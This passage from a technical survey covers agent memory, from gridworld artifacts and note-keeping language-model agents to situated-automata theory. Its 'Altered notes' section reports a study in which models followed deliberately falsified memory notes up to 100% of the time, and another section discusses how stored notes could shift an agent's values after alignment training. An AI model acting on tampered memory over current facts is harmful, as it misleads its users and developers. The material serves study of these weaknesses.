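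Harutyunyan and colleagues propose coherence, a good fit between agent and environment, as a principle. In their sketch, a feature of the environment and the agent's weight for it are both complex numbers, each with a size and an angle. Multiplying the feature by the conjugate of the weight gives a real part proportional to the cosine of the difference between the angles, and an imaginary part proportional to its sine. When the angles match, the imaginary part is zero and the real part is as large as it can be. The agent still seeks a high real value, and the imaginary part measures how poorly the agent fits its surroundings. They leave the algorithms for later work and report no experiments.

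On a simpler account, a useful write is an ordinary instrumental action, a means to a later reward. Raising the peg at the lamp earns no immediate reward, but neither does driving into the corridor, which needs no second principle to explain it. In the enlarged decision problem, a write is one component of an action, and the reward function does not change. The agents of Peshkin and colleagues and of Toro Icarte and colleagues learned to write from the task reward alone.

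Harutyunyan and colleagues are right about many learning algorithms. The two-action example shows that an agent that improves gradually from reward may never learn to make a useful mark. But the policy it misses earns more reward than the one it finds, so the failure lies in the search. Better credit assignment or a better store can fix it without changing what the agent maximises.

The simpler account may also explain their Tetris example, though it looks like a harder case. Expert players physically turn a falling piece more often than necessary, when they could turn it in their heads. Turning the piece on the screen may be the better way to score if imagining the rotation is slow or unreliable. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that this explanation requires an agent to perceive all the computing it uses, and to decide how much computing to use on that decision. A player who learns from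 results needs to do neither, because slow or mistaken rotations already affect the score. If an agent trained for coherence learned to take notes faster than a well-designed reward learner, that would be evidence for the new principle as a training method. Showing that reward is the wrong description of the goal would require an agent that keeps organising its workspace even when doing so reduces its reward overall.

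### Artifacts and externalised memory

Designers had given all these agents a store and actions for writing to it. Martin and colleagues asked whether an ordinary feature of a place, such as a visible path, could serve as memory when nobody intended it to.

Their definition of an artifact, which the previous section gave in simplified form, reads as follows. An observation o is an artifact if, whenever the agent observes o at a time t, there is some earlier time t′ and some different observation o′ such that the agent observed o′ at t′. Their theorem is that a history H containing an artifact can lose one observation, leaving a shorter sequence H′, with no loss of information about the next observation:

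I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

I(X; Y) is the mutual information of X and Y, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. For the proof, suppose that seeing o at time t guarantees that the agent saw o′ exactly k steps earlier. Delete that earlier observation from H to get H′. A standard identity gives

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; Oₜ₋ₖ | H′)

The last term is what the deleted observation o′ adds for someone who already has H′. Since H′ still contains o, and o guarantees o′, the term is zero and the two sides are equal.

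The proof assumes a particular o′ and a particular k, but the definition fixes neither, so it covers any observation that never comes first. For example, a robot might go straight from the lamp to the junction, turn, and then see whether it was right. The junction counts as an artifact because the robot always sees red or green before it. Deleting the lamp's color from the history, as in the proof, would remove the one bit that determines whether a left turn succeeds. In slides for a symposium in May 2026, Martin and colleagues revised the definition so that o′ is fixed and only its time can vary. That repairs the proof as long as the shortened history shows where the gap is, because anyone can then fill the gap with o′.

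A second problem is that the theorem is about the number of observations, not the number of bits. If the rest of the history already determines an observation, an efficient code uses no bits for it, so H and H′ contain the same amount of information. An agent that stores its observations one by one would still save one entry in its list. The theorem does not measure what the corridor robot's peg saves, which is a bit that the robot would otherwise have to store internally from the lamp to the junction.

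Externalised memory is defined separately, in terms of performance. An agent externalises memory if it performs better in an environment with artifacts than any agent of the same design and equal or lower capacity does in a copy without them. Capacity is the number of weights an agent can adjust while learning. The experiments instead test whether an agent with a path performs at least as well as a larger agent without one. The slides combine the two conditions under the label "a better definition".

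The slides also give the argument for the definition. Achieving a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or the environment. If an agent achieves the same goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have supplied the rest. The first premise is the weak one because a change in the environment can make the goal easier. For example, a straight road takes less skill to drive than a winding one, but it does not serve as the driver's memory.

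The word "memory" adds to the difficulty. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) observe that the word covers many concepts in reinforcement learning, and that the field has no unified method for checking whether an agent has memory. The slides define the term explicitly: "When we say memory, we mean capacity."

### Paths on a grid

The experiments took place on a grid of 13 × 13 cells. Each cell had its own faint random texture of 8 × 8 black and white pixels. The agent could see at most its own cell and the eight around it, an image of 24 × 24 pixels. It could not see walls. It received a reward of 1 when it reached the goal, and then returned to the start. It received no other reward. None of the agents had an internal state that carried information about recent steps, so each acted only on its current observation.

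The simpler agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels. They had between 16 and 576 weights per action. Martin and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each size and then ran 30 fresh random seeds. The average total rewards were:

| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
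| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path 8 steps too long | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

The slides show runs of 200,000 steps. At that length, a total of 6,467 means reaching the goal about once every 31 steps, and 184 means about once every 1,090. In the main comparison, an agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path earned more than three times as much as one with 64 weights that could not, a gap of over ten standard errors. Martin and colleagues infer that the smaller agent externalised at most 48 weights per action.

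The result for the shortest path is solid. An agent with 256 weights and the path earned 1,913 more than the largest agent without it, a gap of more than four standard errors. Some of the other results are weaker because they depend on the low earnings of the 400-weight agent in the control condition, which had no path. That agent earned 407 less than the 256-weight agent. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about 568, so it is probably due to chance, but it makes the 400-weight agent easy to beat.

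The 256-weight agent earned 7,657 with landmarks, which were shapes such as circles and squares, and 7,599 with its own fading trail. Both pass the paper's test because these scores are well above the 400-weight control's 6,434, but both would fail against the 576-weight control, which earned 7,784. If the 400-weight control had scored about 7,270, on a straight line between the scores of the next smaller and larger controls, both advantages would shrink from around 1,200 to less than 400, which is under one standard error. The 256-weight agent with the random path beats the 576-weight control, but also by less than one standard error.

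### What the path did for the agent

The linear agents with fewer weights also saw less. An agent with 16 weights saw only the 16 pixels at the centre of its cell, while one with 576 saw the whole image. The textures identify the cells, but if each pixel is black independently with a probability of 0.1, the central 16 pixels are all white in about 19% of cells, or 31 of the 169, and these cells look identical to the smallest agent. At 64 pixels the problem almost disappears. A path through the centre of a cell gave the smallest agent something to see, so when it did badly without a path, its limited view may have been as much the cause as its low capacity.

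An agent that sees the whole image can identify its cell from its current observation, so its history adds nothing and a memoryless policy can be optimal. But it may still be unable to express the right values as a weighted sum of pixels. Martin and colleagues put the theoretical minimum for this at 169 dimensions, one for each cell. They explain that when the shortest path is visible, a few horizontal and vertical pixels are enough to indicate a good action. The path then simplifies the value function without providing any information about the agent's past.

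The results for the misleading path support the same conclusion. This path heads towards the goal and then turns off, yet it helped agents with 576 weights about as much as the shortest path did (9,553 against 9,514). Martin and colleagues take such results as evidence that the agents did not just follow paths. The agents could instead have used the path as a set of conspicuous features for telling one part of the grid from another. For the smallest agent, which could hardly tell places apart, only a path that led to the goal helped much.

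Martin and colleagues also tested DQN, which estimates values with a neural network. Every agent saw the full image, so the agents differed in capacity but not in field of view. Seeing the shortest path raised the average total reward at all eight network sizes. But among networks of equal depth, no smaller network with the path clearly beat a larger one without it. In the closest case, a three-layer network with 16 units per layer averaged 4,313 with the path, and one with 32 units averaged 4,179 without it, a difference slightly smaller than its standard error. The evidence that the path replaced capacity is therefore much weaker than for the linear agents.

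The definition calls for the control to be a copy of the environment without artifacts, but the grid without a path still has them. Every episode begins in the same cell, so any view distinguishable from the starting view guarantees that the agent saw the starting view earlier. The experiments therefore compare grids with and without a path, and the comparison does not depend on the definition of an artifact.

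Only the fading trail condition has external memory in the sense used here, because the agent's own movements produced the marks. Each move drew a thin, broken line between two cells. At every step the program picked 300 pixels at random and erased them with a probability of 0.25. If it picked them from the whole 104 × 104 image, a marked pixel had a half-life of about 100 steps, or roughly four trips to the goal for an agent with 256 weights. The trail thus combined several recent trips, and according to the slides it became optimal over time. The agent had no separate action for drawing the trail and no reward for leaving a good one.

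DQN could not learn a good policy under these conditions. It trains on a large stock of old experiences, most of which would date from when the trail looked different. Linear Q-learning still worked, but at 256 weights the gain over an equally large agent without a trail was 757, or about 1.4 standard errors.

To test whether an agent uses its own past, an experimenter could replace its trail with that of another agent learning the same task at the same rate. If the agent does equally well, it benefits from having a marked route, whichever agent made it. In the corridor, a robot that sees another robot's peg can only guess, because the other robot passed a different lamp.

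## Language-model agents that keep notes in files

The agents in the previous section had to learn from reward that making a mark was useful. A language model can instead follow a written instruction to keep notes, and developers now rely on this in agents that write software, search the web and answer customers. A program runs the model in a loop, carries out the commands it produces and returns the results to it as text. The notes go into files that remain after the conversation ends.

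The agent needs the files because its model cannot retain much by itself. Training sets the model's weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. Beyond the weights, the model has only the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Memory as Asset* (2026) describes early agents of this kind as stateless, because their behaviour depended only on the current prompt and the limited window. Long tasks overflow the window. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested four coding agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) and set one of them to compress its conversation at 60% of a 256,000-token limit.

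If a modeller draws the agent's boundary around the model and its context window, the text in the window is part of the agent's internal state and the files are external memory.

### One cycle of writing and reading

*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) describes an agent building a website for finding plumbers. The agent previews the site on a narrow screen and sees that the cards listing the plumbers overflow. The website's files hold the current code, but they don't record which preview exposed the defect, what the agent thinks caused it or whether it has checked a repair. The agent therefore writes two notes, a detailed account of the inspection and a short list of the remaining work. The outer program then deletes the earlier conversation. It keeps both notes and gives the agent the location of the short one, but not its text. To continue, the agent has to open the file, read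 about the defect and go back to the cards.

After the deletion, the agent cannot distinguish two pasts that left the same files and the same prompt. The researchers use this in a test much like lowering the corridor robot's peg. They rerun the agent from the same point, leaving the website intact but removing the description of the defect, and compare how well it recovers.

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the commands for one such system. The model can view, create, edit, insert into, rename and delete files in one folder. The developer's own program carries out each command and returns the result, so writing a note is an action and reading one is an observation. The model automatically receives an instruction to look in the folder before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works. The instruction includes the warning "Your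 context window might be reset at any moment".

For software projects that take many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the agent create a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session. In each later session, the agent reads both at the start and updates the log at the end. It should mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end, because in the next session it will have no other record of whether the feature works.

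### Files, searchable stores and summaries

The systems in use in 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how they choose what to keep and how they bring it back.

| Design | What outlasts the window | What selects it | How it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain files | text in a folder | the agent's own edits | the program loads it, or the agent opens the file |
| Searchable store | extracted facts, or notes on blocks of conversation | a separate extraction step | a search ranks entries against the request |
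| Automatic summary | a shortened conversation | a step that runs near the window's limit | it takes the place of the old text |

With plain files, the designer has to choose between loading a note every time and leaving the agent to open it. A note always loaded uses part of the context window, and an agent may never open one it has to look for. According to *Memorix* (2026), coding agents load instruction files such as AGENTS.md in full before they start, and read other files only on demand. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) has one file for general lessons and one for past episodes. After each reset, it sees the whole lessons file but only a one-line summary of each entry in the episodes file.

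Searchable stores suit histories that are too long to load. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, built a deliberately simple one called BRIDGE. It cuts a conversation into blocks of up to 2,000 tokens, and a model writes a note on each. For a new request, BRIDGE ranks the blocks once by shared words and once by similarity of meaning. A block that comes r₁-th in one ranking and r₂-th in the other scores

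1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

A block ranked tenth in both rankings scores 0.0286, higher than the 0.0264 for a block ranked first in one and fortieth in the other. The model then receives the ten highest-scoring blocks in chronological order, three in their original wording and seven as notes. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems more elaborate than this one, including Mem0, which keeps separate facts, and Zep, which links facts in a network and marks old ones as no longer valid.

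An automatic summary requires the least work from the agent. Anthropic's version, called compaction, summarises the whole conversation as it nears the limit of the context window. MemAgent keeps a running text of limited length, for example 1,024 tokens, and overwrites it as it reads. Because this text stays in the window, it works like the corridor robot's bit, but is much larger. Anthropic suggests combining compaction with files that preserve anything important the summary drops.

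A model may manage its memory badly because it usually hasn't been trained to do so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents could keep a growing folder of notes in order. All but the strongest model let the folder become disorganised. Good organisation roughly halved the effort of finding things when there was a lot of material, but it didn't itself improve any agent's answers. Changing the set of file tools altered the folder as much as changing the model did.

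### Agents with and without notes

The corridor experiment has a close counterpart in work by Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*. They wrote 150 scenarios in which a model could not choose correctly without a stored fact, such as a request to book "my usual airline". Each scenario had three options. They tested four small versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, with no note, a correct note and an outdated note:

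| Weights in the model | No note | Correct note | Outdated note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37% correct | 94% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion | 35% | 99% | 0% |
| 4 billion | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| 8 billion | 37% | 100% | 0% |

The models could only guess without a note, but the largest model followed a note every time it had one. If a fraction s of its notes were out of date, it would be right in a fraction 1 − s of cases, so keeping notes would beat guessing unless more than about 63% of them were outdated.

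In another 150 scenarios, the prompt already contained the current value. All four models were right at least 98% of the time without a note, so a correct note could raise their accuracy by at most two percentage points. How much a note helps depends on what the rest of the agent's observation leaves out, as it did for the robot at the junction.

This may explain why the results for coding agents are so weak. Gloaguen and colleagues studied advice files that come with a software project, which the agent reads but did not write during the task. They gave the agents 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real programming problems, and 138 from a new set of less popular projects. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Files written by a model lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set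 and 2% on the second. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the model-written files raised costs by 20% and 23%. Most of them included an overview of the project, which did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner. An agent that can search the code already has that information. GPT-5.1 mini spent steps looking for advice files that were already in its context window.

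*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested Claude and Codex agents in 288 runs with no context file, a file that was always loaded, or a set of files to consult on demand. Any effect on correctness was at most 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex. Because the study used 32 tasks, it could not rule out a gain that developers would care about.

Anthropic reports a clearer benefit for notes that an agent writes as it works. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes an internal test on multi-step searches. Deleting old search results from the context window improved performance by 29%, and also letting the agent keep notes raised the improvement to 39%. Performance with notes was therefore about 8% higher than with deletion alone (1.39/1.29 ≈ 1.08). Anthropic gives only these relative figures, for its own product, so it is hard to know how far the result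 would carry over to other tasks.

A model can also do worse with notes than with the full text when it can read all of it. On EverMemBench, a set of questions about histories of around a million tokens, BRIDGE scored 7.1 percentage points below the same model reading the entire history, and published memory systems scored 13 to 20 points below it. However, BRIDGE gave the model only 5,000 to 7,000 tokens per question, far fewer than the full history.

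### What summaries and searches lose

A summary leaves out details before anyone knows which will matter. When Liu and colleagues had BRIDGE show the model only its notes, without the original wording, the model's score on questions about what an assistant had said earlier fell by 30.2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues found that each further layer of compression or fact extraction discarded more. On questions that depended on time, most of the memory systems did worse than a model reading the raw history. A record can also be wrong from the start. The system in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) checks that each note refers to real evidence, but cannot guarantee that the note reports it correctly.

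Different ways of shortening a history lose different things. Liu and colleagues built tests in which an ordinary request depended on earlier history that it did not mention. In some tests, a user had once mentioned that every public entry point to a service must limit how often people can call it, and later asked for a new entry point. LangMem, which stores separate facts, did best on these tests. In others, a programmer had followed the same convention in several pieces of code without ever stating it. BRIDGE did best on those, because a list of facts does not preserve the form of an example.

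BRIDGE failed on the rules because the model often did not act on the rule it read. The search retrieved the rule in all 20 scenarios that the researchers checked. The corridor robot that raises its peg correctly and then ignores it fails in the same way. Displaying the rule more prominently closed most of the gap.

Searches also return the wrong note. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the evidence became older. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error, in which an old note displaces a newer one. They tested a memory system, LightMem, on histories in which a later event had made an earlier statement obsolete. When asked directly whether the old statement still held, LightMem ranked the old evidence first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence first in 5.2%. The new evidence was usually among the top 20 results, but even then the final answer was wrong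 more than half the time.

### Notes that go out of date

The corridor robot's peg could not become outdated, because it recorded the colour the lamp had at the start. Many notes, however, record things that can change. A note that a user cycles to work may be accurate when the agent writes it and wrong after the user breaks a leg, even though nobody has edited the file.

Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios of this kind, in which no later message states that the old information is out of date. They asked three questions about each. The first was direct, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second presupposed the old fact, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as planning the week's commute.

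Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model they tested, was right 55.2% of the time overall. When the new message was about the same fact as the old one, the model answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of those that assumed the old fact. It did worse on every kind of question when the change was indirect, as with the broken leg. The newest models in the study date from March 2026, so current ones may do better.

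Adding a memory system seldom helped. GPT-4o mini scored 8.7% when it read the history itself, which the researchers had shortened to fit its context window without removing the relevant evidence. It scored 17.8% with LightMem and between 5.1% and 8.3% with four other systems. Chao and colleagues then built a system that reviews old notes whenever new information arrives and marks each one as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With the same model, this system scored 68.0%, though it still handled the ordinary requests correctly less than half the time. The size of the gain suggests that contradictory notes left side by side caused much of the problem, but the system needs to be tried on other tests because the same researchers designed both it and this test.

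### Altered notes

An agent with shared memory is more likely to read something it did not write. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, agents can share what they have learned with each other, and developers can manage the stored files directly. A shared file resembles a peg that two robots use.

Hu and Ramachandran studied how models respond to altered notes, though the researchers made the changes themselves and no outsider broke into a store. They took scenarios in which the prompt already contained the correct value and added an outdated note, first in a plain form and then in versions altered to look more credible. The three larger models almost completely ignored the plain note, but they followed the most altered version in 72%, 93% and 100% of cases, from smallest to largest. The smallest model tested followed the plain note in 19% of cases and the most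 altered version in 63%. The largest model, which had been the safest or tied for safest with the plain note, was therefore the most vulnerable to a convincing one.

The models also followed misleading text that was not labelled as memory, so the weakness is not specific to notes. When a separate step resolved the conflict before the models saw the prompt, all four again answered almost everything correctly. The experiment used fixed prompts and models much smaller than those in commercial agents, and it does not show how often anyone tampers with notes in practice.

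### One set of weights, two files

Let θ stand for a model's weights, f for the contents of a file that it reads, and c for the rest of the text in its window. The probability of an action a is then

p(a | f, c; θ)

Replacing f can change what the agent does while θ and c stay the same. In one of Hu and Ramachandran's scenarios, a model has to book a meeting room, and the 8-billion-weight model books whichever room the stored note gives, Room A or Room B. In the scenarios that depended on a stored fact, it followed the note every time, whether the note was correct or outdated.

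A file can also change how an agent works. Gloaguen and colleagues found that coding agents used uv, a program that installs and manages Python software, an average of 1.6 times per task when the advice file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Projects whose files mention uv may differ in other ways, but the agents also used uv more when they attempted the same tasks with a file than without one. The files did not significantly change how many tasks the agents solved. Instructions in a file can also give an agent a goal.

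### Whether memory changes an agent after training

Developers train and test a model before release partly to align it, which means making it behave as they intend. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory can undo some of this work. Agents that learn on the job will be more useful, so companies will build them. Most of what such an agent records will be harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in, but some conclusions will change how it applies its values. An agent trained to be helpful and honest towards people might conclude that some AI systems are people, store that belief, and from then on apply those values to these systems too. Developers would like to block such lessons and keep the useful ones, but Herd doubts that they can separate the two cleanly.

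Herd wrote in April 2025 that he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. File tools now let an agent choose what to record, and *CrystalMem* (2026) describes a line of research on agents that improve by storing experience without changing their weights.

Replies to Herd differ on how large the effect is. The writer gwern saw no big impact from ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. He thought it was mostly a search over past text, since the model either had information from another session or did not. Another commenter, Raphael Roche, felt instead that the model came to share his values as its memory file filled up. Neither had run a controlled comparison. Herd's examples, such as chatbots that begin to claim self-awareness, are also anecdotal, and he calls the evidence noisy.

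The commenter plex accepted the argument and drew the bleaker conclusion that most current alignment work will fail on future systems. Herd replied that a learning agent has a language model at its core, so training that model still matters. The formula above partly supports him, because training sets θ, which determines how the agent responds to every possible file, including one with a strange conclusion about who counts as a person. But developers can test only some of those files, and an agent that has worked for a year may have written one unlike any they tested.

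Notes in plain language have an advantage over changes to the weights because people can read and correct them. *Is this machine playing?* gives this as a reason to value file memory. Reading and correcting notes would help most if a single sentence had caused a change in the agent, and less if the change came from hundreds of ordinary notes that each looked harmless.

The experiments with uv and with stored facts show that a file can change what a model does after training, but not that an agent's own notes gradually shift its values. Herd suggests looking for such a shift by giving agents existing memory systems and letting them work in simulated text environments. The agents would not need to be very competent for a change in their beliefs to be visible.

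## What a machine's state says about the world depends on the world it is in

Changing a file changed what a language model did, although its weights stayed the same. A change in a machine's surroundings can also alter what its internal state indicates about the world, even if the machine behaves as before. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling formalized this idea in the 1980s with situated-automata theory, which models a robot and its environment as two connected automata. They wanted to design robots whose internal states reliably tracked conditions outside them.

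### Information and possibility

Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, define what it takes for a variable x in a machine to carry the information that p, where p is some condition in the world. They write this K(x, p). In a world state s,

K(x, p) holds if p is true in every possible world state in which x has the value it has in s.

The variable's value only has to rule out every possibility in which p is false. The variable does not have to resemble a sentence, and nobody has to interpret it.

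A world state includes the machine and its environment, so both help determine which world states are possible. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) write in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* that "the world is not fully determined until we have fixed the embedded automaton".

Let x be the corridor robot's reading of the peg at the junction, 1 for up and 0 for down. The same robot, with the same program, works in three buildings. In the first, only the robot moves the peg, and a red lamp means the destination is on the left. In the second, a cleaner may also raise or lower the peg while the robot is in the corridor. In the third, only the robot moves the peg, but an electrician has wired the lamps in reverse, so a red lamp means the destination is on the right.

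| Building | Possible cases at the junction | What x = 1 carries about the lamp | What x = 1 carries about the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the robot moves the peg | red, up, left; green, down, right | it was red | left is correct |
| A cleaner also moves it | red or green, with the peg up or down | nothing | nothing |
| Lamps wired in reverse | red, up, right; green, down, left | it was red | right is correct |

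In the third building, the robot's reading is enough to determine which way it should go, but the robot goes the wrong way every time. A machine's state can therefore carry information that the machine uses badly.

Small changes to the story change the entries in the table. If the cleaner only ever raises pegs, a lowered peg still carries "the lamp was green", while a raised one carries nothing. If an engineer reprograms the robot to raise the peg on green instead of red, a raised peg in the first building carries "the lamp was green", even though the sensor is the same.

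The information that x = 1 carries also depends on which possibilities the modeller counts. An engineer who doesn't know whether the robot will go to the first building or the third has to allow for both. For her, x = 1 carries the information that the lamp was red, but not which way to go. Suppose the robot has a second sensor that reads a building number on the wall. The number alone doesn't determine the way either, but x and the number together do. Rosenschein and Kaelbling show that a pair of variables always leaves open exactly the possibilities that both variables leave open, so designers can develop parts of a machine separately and then combine them.

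### A circuit that contains no sentences

Many AI researchers of the time gave a robot a set of logical sentences and a program that drew conclusions from them as the robot moved. This was often too slow for a robot that had to react continuously. Rosenschein and Kaelbling moved the reasoning to the design stage. The designer writes down how the world changes and what each sensor reading and internal value should mean. A compiler then does the deductions in advance and produces a circuit.

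The designer assigns each value m of the internal state a meaning M(m), which is a condition in the world. A second function, R, works in the opposite direction. Given a condition, it picks a value whose meaning follows from that condition. A third function, S, takes a condition that holds now and gives the strongest condition that must hold one step later. When the sensor reading is o and the internal state is m, the next internal state is

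u(m, o) = R(S(Mₒ ∩ M(m)))

where Mₒ is the meaning of the reading and ∩ means that both conditions hold. The circuit thus combines the reading with the old state and moves to a value that will be correct at the next step.

For the corridor robot with one bit, let 1 mean that the robot has passed a red lamp and 0 mean that it has not. The robot has passed no lamps at the start, so the bit begins at 0. If the robot reads red, it will have passed a red lamp at the next step, so R gives 1. After any other reading, whichever condition held before still holds, so the bit stays the same. This is the update rule from the first section, derived here from a description of the corridor.

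A proof by induction shows that the internal state stays correct at every step if the designer's facts are true and the readings mean what the designer assumed. The finished circuit contains no formula such as "the robot has passed a red lamp" and performs no logical inference.

The team's compiler, Ruler, accepts rules similar to those of the logic programming language Prolog. In one example, a variable holds a lower bound on Fred's age as a pair of values. The pair (1, 14) means Fred is at least 14, and any pair beginning with 0 means nothing is known. To combine two valid bounds, the circuit keeps the larger number. To apply the rule that 18-year-olds can vote, it compares the bound with 18. The pair (1, 14) also implies that Fred is at least 13, at least 12, and so on, but the circuit doesn't have to store these conclusions.

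A designer can stop the compiler early and still get a correct circuit, although the circuit may track less than it could have. The method needs a restricted language because, with an unrestricted one, the compiler could be given problems that no program can solve. Rosenschein and Kaelbling report that Ruler worked on several small examples, which is modest evidence that it would work for anything as complicated as a working robot.

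### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Ruler needs an explicit description of the environment, but most robots depend on facts that their designers never stated. Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* develops a way to recover those facts and applies it to Polly, a robot that gave tours of MIT's AI laboratory. Polly avoided obstacles by turning towards the side with more free floor.

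A more general robot could measure free floor with two cameras. It would match features between the two images, work out how far away they are and project them onto the floor. But the laboratory's carpet looks uniform from a distance, so there are no features to match. The system has to treat the featureless area as flat, and it would do the same if the area were a cliff of uniform material.

Polly uses a method that needs much less computation. In a single image, it starts at the bottom of each column of pixels and moves up until it meets visible texture. The higher it gets, the more free floor there is in that direction. This works if objects rest on a flat floor, so that more distant ones appear higher in the image, and if the objects have texture and the carpet does not. Polly's program contains neither assumption, except perhaps in a comment.

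Horswill explains such a mechanism by deriving it from a more general one, in steps that each preserve its behaviour as long as the environment meets some constraint. He calls the set of environments in which a machine works its habitat, H. If the general machine g becomes the specialised machine s through steps that rely on constraints C₁ to Cₙ, then

Hₛ ⊇ H_g ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

The specialised machine works wherever the general one works and all the constraints hold, and it may work elsewhere too. The derivation also shows which step to repair when the machine is moved to a new environment. A patterned carpet would break only the step that uses texture to identify the floor, so a designer could substitute a colour detector and keep the rest.

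The corridor robot can be derived similarly, starting from a robot that remembers the lamp's colour internally and looks up the correct arm on a plan of the building. A peg can replace the internal record if nobody else moves the peg, and the rule "up means left" can replace the plan if red means left. The cleaner moves the peg, so the robot needs its internal record again. With the wiring reversed, red no longer means left, so the robot needs a new rule for turning.

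*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) extends this account to conventions and regularities that agents themselves maintain. If the cleaners agreed to leave pegs alone and did so, a raised peg would again carry the information that the lamp was red, without any change to the robot.

### Goals defined by information

Kaelbling and Rosenschein define goals in terms of information as well. They choose one top-level condition N, which they call "Nirvana", and define

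G(x, p) = K(x, p → N)

In other words, x has the goal p if it carries the information that p implies N. It follows that if x has the goal q and carries the information that p implies q, then x also has p as a subgoal. Gapps, a companion language to Ruler, takes a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and compiles them into a circuit that chooses actions.

On this definition, forgetting and commitment are the same thing. A hungry agent might have a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. If one of its variables records only the sandwich, a designer can say either that the variable has lost the information about the apple or that it commits the agent to opening the right drawer.

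For the corridor robot, let N be the condition that it ends up in the correct arm, and suppose the designer has not yet fixed which way it turns at the junction. In the first building, x = 1 carries the information that turning left implies N, so x = 1 has the goal of turning left. In the third building, x = 1 has the goal of turning right. If the designer then installs the old rule, the robot still turns left there. The definition specifies what the robot should do given its information, which may differ from what it does.

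The definition also fails once the designer has fixed the robot's turns. In the first building the robot then always succeeds, so x = 1 carries N itself. Any condition implies something that is certain to be true, so every p becomes a goal. Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledge a milder oddity, that a contradiction always counts as a goal, and set it aside as trivial. Their definition is useful to a designer who is still choosing the robot's rules, but it is a poor account of what a finished robot wants.

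### Things identified by their role

In the corridor there was one lamp and one peg, so it was clear which objects the robot's state concerned. Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* deals with a busier environment, a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at the bees that chase it. A conventional program would name every block and record its position, as in "(at block-213 427 991)", an example from the course notes *Situated Activity*. Pengi instead has states for "the-block-I'm-pushing" and "the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-block-next-to-me".

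Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls this deictic representation. It identifies things by their relation to the agent and their role in what the agent is doing. The same internal state can therefore be about one block now and another a moment later. A rule for the block next to the penguin works for any block, and the program does not have to search a list of named blocks for the right one. Situated-automata theory can accommodate this because it already allows p to be a condition such as "it is raining now", whose truth changes with time.

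An agent that represents only roles cannot tell whether the bee chasing it is the one that chased it a minute ago. Agre argues that knowing this kind of identity rarely helps. But the robot with a row of 100 pegs needs to know it, because it can't work out which peg to look at from the description "the peg I used today".

### Whether these states are symbols

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, objected that supposedly nonsymbolic systems such as Pengi contain many symbols. They defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something. "The-bee-that-is-chasing-me" designates whichever bee is doing so. The words "this" and "she" also change what they refer to, and it would be strange to call them nonsymbolic. Vera and Simon made the same argument about Rodney Brooks's mobile robots, which convert sonar readings into numbers and the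 numbers into motor commands. The argument also applies to the corridor robot's bit, which stands for a red lamp and causes a left turn.

Clancey (1993), in a reply with the same main title, *Situated Action*, argued that such a broad definition puts vending machines, situated automata, cats and people in one category and therefore explains little about any of them. He also distinguished symbols that an agent itself interprets from patterns that only an observer interprets. For example, a biologist can read DNA as a code, but the organism itself does not interpret it.

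Vera and Simon are right that these machines have internal states that stand for things. Rosenschein and Kaelbling would agree, because their method begins by giving each state a meaning. They deny only that the running machine has to store formulas and reason with them. That is a practical matter. *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* (Kaelbling 1993) argues that traditional symbolic representations are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, but are sometimes the better choice. Compiling everything in advance also has a drawback. Vera and Simon point out that Pengi needs rules beforehand for every situation that can arise in the game.

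### Why carried information cannot be false

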